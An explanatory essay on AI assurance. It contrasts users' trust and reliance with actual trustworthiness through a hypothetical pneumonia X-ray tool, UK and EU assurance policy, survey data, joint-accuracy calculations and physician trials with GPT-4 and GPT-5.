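# Raising user trust versus raising trustworthiness in AI assurance programs

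## What are trust, reliance and trustworthiness?

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. The system's maker, the organisation that uses it, or a third party such as an auditor or certification body may do this work. It includes accuracy tests, documentation, explanations of a system's output, training for users, and certificates. Many of its funders hope that people who trust AI will use it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) observe in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that computer scientists now build systems in ways they hope will win trust and so increase use. But users' trust in a system can rise even when the system has not improved.

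Suppose a hospital uses a tool that flags possible pneumonia on chest X-rays, and one in ten of its outputs is wrong. The vendor redesigns the screen without changing the model. The new screen has a cleaner layout, the logo of a well-known company and a sentence of explanation under each result. The doctors' average trust rating for the tool rises from 3.2 to 4.1 out of 5, but one output in ten is still wrong.

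Trust went up. It is a user's attitude, made up of the expectation that a system will do what is needed and the willingness to depend on it. Reliance is behaviour, which here means acting on a system's output instead of one's own judgment or another source. The hospital has no figures on reliance. The error rate measures reliability, which is how often a system gives correct output on the cases that arise in use. Reliability is one part of trustworthiness, which consists of the properties of a system and of those behind it that would justify trust, whether or not anyone trusts them. If the vendor knew that the tool often failed on X-rays from portable machines and didn't disclose it, both the tool and the vendor would be less trustworthy, even with the same error rate.

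Attitude and behaviour are only loosely correlated. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on people working with automated machinery, Lee and See (2004) describe how beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. A doctor who trusts the X-ray tool may have no time to open it, or may find that opening it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely more on a source they trust less. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study based on interviews and think-aloud sessions, found that students trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more, because it was always available, kept them anonymous and spared them the social discomfort of asking a person. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones,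 but revised their judgments about as much after advice from either. A trust rating of 4.1 is therefore weak evidence of how much the doctors rely on the tool.

### Well-placed trust

In her June 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill called having more trust a stupid aim. Trust can be misplaced, as it was by the investors who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Her aim is to trust the trustworthy but not the untrustworthy, which requires judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. An institution can't rebuild trust on its own, because other people decide whether to give it, but it can be trustworthy and provide evidence of this that outsiders can use.

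O'Neill's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* applies the argument to audit, a close relative of AI assurance. She holds that audit is properly linked to trust only because auditors who do it well reveal who is trustworthy and who is not, and that audit that encourages trust in the untrustworthy is not worth having. She gives opinion polls little weight as evidence. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists, but those figures describe the respondents' attitudes. It is much harder to find out whether a given doctor is truthful, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide the fact. O'Neill also counts misplaced mistrust as a failure, and gives the example of parents who refused the MMR vaccine and so risked measles for their own and other people's children.

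One of her supporting claims is shaky. In the lecture, she says the polls show that trust declined over decades of increasingly strict accountability, and she takes this as a sign that stricter accountability is the wrong remedy. But in the talk, she finds little evidence of a decline in the polls. Her argument about aims does not depend on whether the polls show one. By her standard, the hospital's 4.1 is another poll result and does not give anyone a reason to use the tool.

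### Matching trust to capability

Lee and See represent well-placed trust on a graph, with a system's capability on the horizontal axis and a person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust is calibrated along the diagonal, where it matches capability. Overtrust lies above the line and distrust lies below it. The redesign moved the hospital's doctors straight up, because their trust rose and the tool's capability did not. Whether that did harm depends on where they started. Doctors who had trusted the tool too little are now nearer the line, while those who had trusted it about right now trust it too much. The ratings cannot show which happened, because nobody knows what score out of 5 a tool with one error in ten deserves.

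Trust that matches a system's average performance can still be too high or too low in particular situations. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function of the system or to the whole of it. Suppose the X-ray tool errs on 4% of images from the fixed machine and 34% of images from portable ones, and a fifth of all images are portable. The overall error rate is still 10%, but a doctor whose trust fits that rate will trust the tool far too much on portable images and slightly too little on the rest. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust, not greater trust", and suggest that in some circumstances a simpler, less capable system may serve better than a more capable one that its users cannot understand.

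Lee and See describe problems in how people use automation with two terms that Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. When the navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, undermining their potential benefit.

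Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which are likely when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. If one patient in 100 has a condition, an alarm that catches every case but also sounds for 5% of healthy patients will be false about five times out of six. Staff who learn to ignore it are responding to its actual record, which a campaign to raise their trust would not change. Parasuraman and Riley also describe "automation abuse", in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with the machine.

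Trust can also match capability by luck, which is why its cause matters. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue that a user trusts a system only if the user has something to lose from a bad output. They also require an explicit statement of what the user trusts the system to do, which they call a contract. A contract might concern accuracy, privacy or fairness. They then distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and adds that trust may be appropriate without being warranted. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a patient who follows a good system's drug recommendation merely because the system is convenient. The patient gets a sound recommendation this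 time, but the same habit would lead the patient to follow a bad system.

The hospital's extra trust may be warranted even though the model did not change. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time, no better than chance, but right more often for some groups of people than for others. An explanation that reveals which groups does not improve the model's performance, but it lets users anticipate when the model will be correct, so they have good reason to trust it more in those cases. On this account, trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A new screen could give users that access.

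According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically test whether trust is appropriate by changing a system's trustworthiness and checking whether reliance changes accordingly. The vendor in the hospital case instead kept the system the same and changed what surrounded it. The doctors' trust still changed, so something other than the error rate must have caused it.

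### How users judge a system from cues

In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) explain such movements with their Trustworthiness Assessment Model, a theoretical proposal adapted from psychologists' accounts of how people judge one another's personalities. People cannot observe a system's actual trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues such as a reported accuracy figure, a wrong output, a response time or a company's logo. The resulting perceived trustworthiness then influences their trust. This perception is accurate only if the cues meet four conditions.

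- A cue must be relevant, in that it varies with actual trustworthiness. Accuracy on this hospital's own patients is highly relevant and the popularity of a brand much less so. A human-like manner may be irrelevant altogether, since designers can give one to any system.
- It must be available. The error rate on portable X-rays helps no doctor if the vendor never publishes it.
- The user must notice it. Time pressure gets in the way, and so does a vendor who puts the figure behind a faint link.
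- The user must interpret it correctly and give it the right weight. Lay people tend to give a few experiences of their own more weight than large-scale tests, and an error at the start of use tends to count for more than the same error later.

Everyone in the hospital notices the logo and tidy layout, but these cues have little bearing on pneumonia. They can raise perceived trustworthiness while teaching the doctors almost nothing about the system's errors. Lee and See report comparable findings from the early web, including an online survey of more than 1,400 people in which a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as its speed of response, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. If the vendor had instead moved the 34% error rate for portable X-rays from the manual to the screen, the system would again be unchanged and the doctors' perception would be closer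 to the truth. Their average trust rating might well have dropped, however, in which case a program that judged redesigns by that rating would have favoured the logo.

Most users never test a system themselves and depend on what others have concluded. Schlicker and colleagues call a certificate, a colleague's recommendation or a vendor's summary a secondary cue, because it comes from someone else's assessment. Such cues save effort, but they also reflect that person's standards and omissions. For example, a designer may give a certification body an accuracy figure but leave out the rates of missed cases and false alarms. People can also have good reasons for different standards. A novice who does worse alone might reasonably accept a diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time, while an expert would want 95%. A skin-cancer classifier that is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80%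 on dark skin meets a 90% standard only for patients with light skin. Schlicker and colleagues therefore define actual trustworthiness relative to a person's standards and task, though the system's characteristics are the same for everyone.

### Trusting machines or only relying on them

Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in AI at all. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the debate, Durán and Pozzi (2025) describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", often responsibility, commitment or goodwill. People rely on a lamp and are disappointed when it fails, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by it. Philosophers disagree about whether AI can supply the extra factor, and whether it needs to.

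*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that AI cannot be trusted. Trusting someone involves having confidence in them, believing them competent and being vulnerable to what they do, and AI can meet those conditions. But on fuller accounts of trust, the person who trusts can also feel betrayed, and expects the other party to act from goodwill or a commitment to the relationship. AI has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility, so Ryan counts our dealings with it as reliance rather than trust. Ryan's practical worry is that talk of trustworthy AI draws responsibility away from the people who develop and use it.

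Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reply that such conditions are too human-centred, since we can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy without supposing that it has goodwill. On their account, trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations, and an artefact's obligations come from its function. A cancer-diagnosis system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the most ordinary tumours still works as designed, so on a theory based only on design plans it would rate as highly as a system that can recognise them. On Simion and Kelp's account it fails an obligation, because recognising ordinary tumours is part of such a system's function. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, take a middle position in which trust has two targets, the assistant and its developers. This partly answers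 Ryan's worry, as does any definition of trustworthiness that includes the people behind the system.

A doctor who accepts a false reading of an X-ray makes the same mistake whether we call it misplaced trust or misplaced reliance, and researchers can count such mistakes. They can also measure the attitude itself. In a preprint cited by Everett and colleagues, participants found it natural to say that they trust the AI but unnatural to say that they trust the moon. Readers who agree with Ryan can take "trust" to mean confidence in a system's performance without changing anything relevant to the hospital case.

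### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

When a tool gives advice case by case and the user either takes it or does not, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts it | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| The user rejects it | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance (a justified rejection) |

Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring output that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting output that is right or rejecting output that is wrong. Automation bias, a related term from psychology, is the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence that it is wrong, or to miss a problem the system didn't flag even when other evidence shows it.

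Suppose the tool in the hospital example reads 1,000 X-rays and is right on 900 of them. Before the redesign, the doctors accepted 720 of the right outputs and 40 of the 100 wrong ones. Their right-advice acceptance, the share of right outputs that users accept, was 80%, and their wrong-advice acceptance was 40%. If they accept 810 right outputs after the redesign and still only 40 wrong ones, that is a clear improvement. If they instead accept 810 right outputs and 80 wrong ones, overreliance has doubled, and the doctors have lost most of their discrimination, meaning how well their acceptance separates right outputs from wrong ones. Their joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with the system's help, still rises. If each X-ray calls for a yes or a no, rejecting an output is the right decision exactly when the output is wrong. The doctors were therefore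 right on 780 X-rays before the redesign (720 accepted, 60 rejected) and would be right on 830 after it (810 accepted, 20 rejected). They would be right on 870 if they still accepted only 40 wrong outputs.

Either outcome is compatible with a trust rating of 4.1 and an error rate of one in ten. Counting how often the doctors follow the tool barely distinguishes the two, with 850 acceptances in the first outcome and 890 in the second. Yet such counts are common, and *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* points out that researchers have used them to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. To fill in the right-hand column of the table, the hospital has to know which outputs were wrong. It can learn this from later diagnoses or from planted errors, which are wrong outputs inserted deliberately to see whether users catch them.

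## What do AI assurance programs aim to raise, and what do they count?

The hospital can find out how many wrong outputs its doctors accept, and a national assurance program could collect the same figure from many organisations. The UK has a national assurance program, but its published figures cover companies, jobs and money. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives the reasoning behind the program. Ministers expect assurance to raise confidence in AI systems, confidence to raise adoption, and adoption to bring economic growth. Jam Kraprayoon, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described nearly the same chain in the Social Market Foundation's July 2024 press release *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year*: "Assurance leads to trust, trust leads to adoption, and adoption leads to innovation."

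*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), an earlier government plan from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), had a stricter aim. CDEI wanted "justified trust", meaning trust in systems that deserve it, and like O'Neill it treated misplaced mistrust as a problem too. An assurer therefore has to gather reliable evidence about a system and explain it in a way that helps people decide whether to trust it. By this standard, an assurer who exposes a bad system and lowers trust in it has succeeded, though a program that judged itself by adoption would count the same result as a setback.

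Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, which summarises a white paper from a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, also aims for justified trust. It begins by observing that adoption is outpacing trust, and cites a 2025 survey in which only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on their country over the next 20 years. This casts some doubt on the idea that trust leads to adoption, since people who are taking up AI faster than they come to trust it must have other reasons for doing so.

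### What the UK program counts

The UK government counts 524 companies in the AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees. It values the market at £1.01 billion in 2024, measured as gross value added (roughly, the companies' sales minus what they buy from other businesses). It projects that this will reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to widespread AI adoption. Elsewhere, its roadmap gives an estimate of 161 "UK-based" assurance firms.

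Most of these numbers come from *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Of the 524 suppliers, the largest group is the 225 that also develop AI. Another 182 are diversified firms, 84 specialise in assurance and 33 are adopters with in-house teams. The study had a much lower forecast for 2035, of £6.53 billion. Frontier Economics, the consultancy that produced this forecast, explains in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* that the market would reach that size if it kept growing at the rate of the previous five years, even if many barriers remained.

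Growth in this market would not show that assurance had caused adoption. DSIT calls assurance a "derivative product", meaning that organisations buy more of it when they use more AI, so the market would grow even if companies adopted AI for an unrelated reason, such as lower prices. Growth also would not show that AI systems had improved. If the vendor of the X-ray tool hired an auditor, the fee would add to the market's value whether or not the auditor found the 34% error rate on portable images.

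The roadmap has no indicator for how often assured systems give wrong output, whether they fail less than other systems, or how many wrong outputs their users accept. The closest figure to an error rate is about assurance tools. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

The government says the quality of AI assurance services is "currently unclear". Some certifications in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issues them. Technical standards for AI are still in development, so it is uncertain what assurers should check systems against. Assurers also struggle to obtain training data and other information from clients who want to protect commercial secrets. DSIT found that most buyers seek assurance to reduce risks to their reputation,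 and these buyers may be content with a favourable report on a system that still has faults.

The government considered three ways to improve quality: certifying the people who do assurance, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start by certifying people because it judged the market too immature for the other two. Certifying a process now, for example, might suggest that experts agree on best practice when they do not. The plan does not include certifying AI products.

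In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to build the new profession, with an initial term of one year. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it, and its members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. The launch statement, BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, quotes the minister Kanishka Narayan, who said that if Britons are to benefit from AI, "they need to be able to trust it". The first-year tasks appear in BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*:

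- a framework of the skills that assurers need
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registration
- requirements for the information that clients should give assurers
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' rules
- recommendations on how the profession should grow.

A year after the roadmap, the technology trade association techUK reported in *One year on* that work was under way on the code, the skills framework and the information requirements. This work could produce better auditors, but it would not show whether the systems they audit make fewer errors. A new Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory, comes closer to showing that. The laboratory's chief executive, Peter Thompson, said at the consortium's launch that measurement science could help ensure consistent and independent tests of claims about safety, robustness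 and performance. Such tests could show how often a system is wrong, but not how often its users notice the errors.

### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk in the EU

The EU also expects trust to increase use. Article 1 of its AI Act, quoted in *Beyond Trustworthy AI*, includes the aim to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) argues that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the law conflated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The proposal banned uses of AI whose risks were unacceptable. Makers of high-risk systems had to reduce the remaining risks to an acceptable level, and the systems had to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks a product against the law's requirements before it goes on sale.

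Part of the objection is about who decides. Under the proposal, developers would do most of the assessing, and for many high-risk systems they could choose between checking their own work and hiring an outside auditor. Developers have a commercial interest in the result, and citizens may see the risks very differently. Laux and colleagues also object to the timing. They think a system's makers and users have to maintain its trustworthiness through continuing controls, communication and accountability, so an assessment made before the sale cannot settle whether it is trustworthy.

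They also doubt that governments can produce trust in this way. The UK required annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, hoping that openness would show scientists to be trustworthy, but public mistrust seems only to have grown. People from groups that have faced discrimination may also have good reason to distrust credentials that satisfy everyone else.

A regulator has to decide whether a product may go on sale, and acceptable risk is a reasonable test for that decision. But knowing that a product passed doesn't help users much in deciding how far to trust it in a particular case. High-risk systems that conform to the Act carry the CE mark, which *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* treats as a heuristic, or mental shortcut. A doctor using the X-ray tool would see the same mark whether the image came from the fixed machine or a portable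 one, though errors are far more common on portable images.

The Act does address overreliance in Article 14, on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. The design must also let overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. However, overseers who know about this tendency can still miss errors, and the article doesn't limit the share of wrong outputs that overseers may accept.

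A 2026 amendment postponed this duty until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### Use has grown while trust has fallen

If AI adoption depended mainly on trust, it should slow when trust falls. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) provides data for a rough test. Their University of Melbourne team surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with partial funding from the professional services firm KPMG. The team had surveyed 17 of those countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT.

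In those 17 countries, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who saw the systems as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. Worry about AI rose from 49% to 62%. Meanwhile, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, and the share who said their organisation used it rose from 34% to 71%.

Adoption grew quickly while trust declined, so a country evidently does not have to raise trust before use can grow. Trust may still have some effect, because people who trusted AI more also tended to use it more, with a correlation of 0.48. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI and 80% used it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. These comparisons cannot show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust, and adoption might have grown even faster if trust had held up.

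The survey also asked whether people check what AI tells them. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports several percentages close together, but they describe different groups of people.

| Finding | Who answered |
|---|---|
| 46% are willing to trust AI | All respondents |
| 66% intentionally use AI with some regularity | All respondents |
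| 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy | Employees |
| 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI | Employees |

Employees who use AI at work may well trust it more than the average respondent does, so the table doesn't show that the same people distrust AI and fail to check it. In the full results, 46% of people were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither, although Melbourne Business School describes more than half as unwilling.

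The answers about unchecked output and mistakes are self-reports, and they count people rather than outputs. The 66% includes employees who skipped a check on a correct answer as well as those who passed on an invented figure, so the survey cannot measure the share of wrong outputs that employees accept. It suggests that overreliance is common, since more than half of employees attribute mistakes of their own to AI. Gillespie and colleagues think that trust fell because people learned about AI's limitations from experience and their reliance became "more considered", but the employees' answers suggest that much reliance is still unconsidered.

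### What reassures people

The survey gives some support to the idea that assurance raises confidence. Four in five respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had assurance mechanisms such as reliability monitoring, human oversight or independent checks. But they were predicting their own reactions, and the question was too general to show whether good evidence would raise their trust more than bad evidence.

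A small British study suggests that many people would not look at the evidence. For *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), the research company Thinks Insight & Strategy held online focus groups with 35 people on behalf of the government. None had heard of AI assurance, and few wanted details of how a system had been tested. They judged products by a familiar brand, a friend's recommendation, a well-made website or a certificate. For most of them, knowing that a product had a certificate was enough to build trust.

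The padlock symbol on a website shows only that the connection is encrypted, and a fraudulent site can have one too. One participant would not use a website without a padlock because such a site was "not secure". Others took symbols of this kind to mean that somebody had checked and approved a service.

Knowledge of assurance did not always affect trust. Participants did not need it for uses that seemed low-risk, such as unlocking a phone with their face, and it was not enough to overcome their concerns about self-driving cars. They wanted the checks to be carried out by an expert body with no financial stake in the product. Thinks Insight & Strategy therefore advised the government to promote "the 'who' rather than the 'what'", and DSIT concluded that shortcuts can build trust effectively in many cases.

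Thirty-five people are too few to represent the public, and the researchers recorded their opinions, not their decisions about right and wrong output. Still, the advice shows how a program could raise confidence without telling users anything about a system's errors. An independent expert's approval is useful if the expert's standards are sound, but the government says it does not yet know the quality of the assurance being sold. A later section covers experiments that test whether certificates help users judge a system.

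### How assurance could raise reliability

Assurance can also improve the systems themselves. Suppose an auditor tests the X-ray tool separately on each type of machine and finds the 34% error rate on portable images. The vendor could retrain the model, or the hospital could stop using the tool on those images. Restricting the tool this way would cut the error rate on the outputs doctors see from 10% to 4%, and any resulting rise in their trust would be justified.

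The Social Market Foundation extends this argument to the whole industry, saying that concerns about security, bias and invented answers slow adoption and that assurance technology could reduce those faults. Some of the methods CDEI describes could do so directly. Performance tests compare a system with set requirements, bias audits check for unfair results, and continuous monitoring can alert a company when its model needs retraining. The UK government has set aside £11 million for a fund to develop new assurance methods, mainly for highly capable AI.

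Customers may also press for such work. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the trade association techUK, reports that investors now ask for assurance evidence before they commit money, and that insurers consider it when deciding on cover. An insurer that pays for accidents has a stronger reason to care about real failure rates than a company that wants a good reputation.

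The argument is plausible, but its supporters have offered few measurements to back it. Partnership on AI lists better products and lower risks among the benefits of assurance but gives no figures for either. A program could test the claim by comparing the error rates of systems before and after assurance, or of assured and unassured systems that do the same job.

Programs also have good reason to worry about too little trust. Before the redesign, the hospital's doctors rejected 180 of the tool's 900 correct outputs. If better evidence persuaded them to accept half of those without accepting any more of the wrong ones, they would make the right decision on 90 more X-rays in every 1,000.

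## When does more reliance improve results, and when does it worsen them?

A change that makes doctors more willing to follow a tool may lead them to accept more of its wrong outputs as well as its right ones. Whether their decisions improve depends on how often the tool is right and on what the doctors would have decided without it.

### How to calculate joint accuracy

The calculation needs five numbers, each between 0 and 1:

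- q, the system's accuracy
- a1, right-advice acceptance
- a0, wrong-advice acceptance
- h1, the user's own accuracy on cases the system gets right
- h0, the user's own accuracy on cases the system gets wrong.

The system gets a share q of all cases right. In these cases, a share a1 of users accept the output and are right too. The others use their own judgment, which is right with probability h1. These cases therefore add q[a1 + (1 − a1)h1] to joint accuracy.

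The system gets the remaining share, 1 − q, wrong. Users who accept these outputs are wrong. Those who reject them (a share 1 − a0) are right with probability h0. Adding the two parts gives:

joint accuracy = q[a1 + (1 − a1)h1] + (1 − q)(1 − a0)h0

In the yes-or-no X-ray example, rejecting a wrong output always gave the right answer. When there are many possible answers, as in most diagnoses, a doctor can reject a wrong output and still choose another wrong answer.

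The formula holds only if acceptance does not depend on whether the user's own answer is right. In practice it often will depend on that, since a doctor who has already found the correct diagnosis is more likely to reject a wrong one from the AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues use nearly the same formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), but they largely avoid this problem by measuring acceptance only when a person's first answer conflicts with the AI's.

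### Two increases in reliance

If acceptance changes while the system and the users' own judgment stay the same, joint accuracy changes by:

q(1 − h1) × (change in a1) − (1 − q)h0 × (change in a0)

The first term contains 1 − h1 because accepting a correct output helps only users who would otherwise have been wrong, and the second contains h0 because accepting an incorrect output hurts only users who would otherwise have been right.

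Suppose the system is right on 80% of cases. Users working alone are right on 75% of the cases the system gets right and 60% of the cases it gets wrong, or 72% overall. The table shows two ways their reliance might rise.

| | Case A, before | Case A, after | Case B, before | Case B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-advice acceptance | 70% | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Wrong-advice acceptance | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
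| Overall acceptance | 64% | 84% | 84% | 89.6% |
| Joint accuracy | 81.2% | 82.8% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

With these numbers, each extra point of right-advice acceptance adds 0.20 points to joint accuracy, and each extra point of wrong-advice acceptance subtracts 0.12. Wrong-advice acceptance rises by 20 points in both cases, which lowers joint accuracy by 2.4 points. In Case A, users also accept many more right outputs, which adds 4 points, for a net gain of 1.6 points. In Case B, users already accepted nearly all the right outputs, so accepting more adds only 0.4 points, and joint accuracy falls by 2 points.

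The users in Case A would have reached 85.2% accuracy if they had accepted the extra right outputs without the extra wrong ones. If they had gone on to accept every output, their accuracy would have fallen to the system's 80%. More reliance can therefore improve the same users' results up to a point and then worsen them.

Accuracy can also rise without users getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows this for yes-or-no decisions. If users cannot tell the difference at all and the system beats chance, their expected accuracy rises the more they follow it. With a system that is right 70% of the time, following a random half of its outputs and rejecting the rest gives 50% accuracy on average, while following all of them gives 70%.

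Schoeffer and colleagues also imagine two explanations, each of which raises people's accuracy with that system from 50% to 60%. The first leads people to follow only 30% of the system's outputs, all of them right. The second leads them to follow 90%, including every wrong one. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures would think the explanations were equally good.

### Mistakes with different costs

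The table treats all mistakes as equally harmful. In 1,000 cases, the change in Case A prevents 40 mistakes that users would have made by ignoring a correct output, and adds 24 that they make by accepting a wrong one. Suppose each prevented mistake would have led to an unnecessary scan, while each added mistake leaves a serious infection untreated. If an untreated infection does twice as much harm as an unnecessary scan, the 24 added mistakes do as much harm as 48 scans, and the change prevents only 40. It therefore does more harm than good, even though accuracy rises.

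A change that adds more mistakes than it prevents can still be worthwhile if the prevented mistakes are harmful enough. The change in Case B prevents 4 mistakes and adds 24, so it would be worthwhile only if each prevented mistake were more than six times as harmful as each added one.

### When reliance rises faster than reliability

Reliance rises faster than reliability when users accept more of a system's wrong outputs and neither improved accuracy nor additional accepted right outputs make up for it. This happens in Case B, but not in Case A if all mistakes are equally serious. To make up for the loss in Case B, the system's accuracy would have to rise from 80% to about 82.7%.

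Users may not correct misplaced reliance by themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice only when they learned the true answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong on every previous question was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

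### More accurate systems

As a system improves, its errors become rarer, so accepting a given share of them does less damage. Suppose the system in Case B were right on 95% of cases instead of 80%, and users' own accuracy on each kind of case stayed the same. The same change in acceptance would then lower joint accuracy by about 0.1 points instead of 2.

Rejecting a system's output is also harder to justify when the system is accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if a system gets 90% of yes-or-no decisions right, anyone who follows fewer than 80% of its outputs must do worse than the system alone.

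Berger and colleagues found that people often held on to their own answers too firmly. They analysed more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of cases where it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where it contradicted them and was wrong. The AI contradicted people correctly in 21% of all cases and incorrectly in 13%. If people had switched 10 percentage points more often in both situations, they would have gained about 21 right answers per 1,000 decisions and lost about 13.

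How people could improve their results depended on the task. In one dataset, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they would have done better simply by following it more. In a set of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people mainly needed to get better at recognising the AI's mistakes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction. People who misjudge how often an AI is right may benefit from seeing its accuracy on test data, but they may still need help judging a particular output.

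Berger and colleagues also tested a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately and, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. No one has to judge the AI's advice. The tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. The procedure accepted more of the AI's errors than people who received its advice did, but also many more of its right answers. It was about 4.5 points more accurate, though it took a second person's time whenever the first disagreed with the AI.

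### Doctors and diagnosis

The best-known evidence that people would do better to rely more on AI comes from a trial in late 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Experts scored the diagnoses, the reasoning behind them and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each physician was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

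The trial did not establish whether the physicians rejected good advice. They may have received worse answers, because they wrote their own prompts, while the researchers refined the prompt they used when testing GPT-4 alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not test any of the proposed reasons for the gap. Goh and colleagues warn against using such models for diagnosis without a physician's oversight. Clinicians had selected and summarised the information in the cases, so GPT-4 did not have to interview or examine anyone.

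*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that doctors rejected right answers, because all the doctors in its AI group received prepared suggestions. The trial tested 97 doctors on difficult written cases of kidney disease. Doctors without AI included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases. The figure was 57.5% for doctors who answered, saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could then revise their answers, and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

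In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Only 1 of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. GPT-5 also appears to have been right in some of those 69 cases, so this does not show that the doctors resisted 68 wrong suggestions. But even if all 68 suggestions had been wrong, doctors who always followed GPT-5 would have gained 93 right answers and lost 68, compared with their actual final answers.

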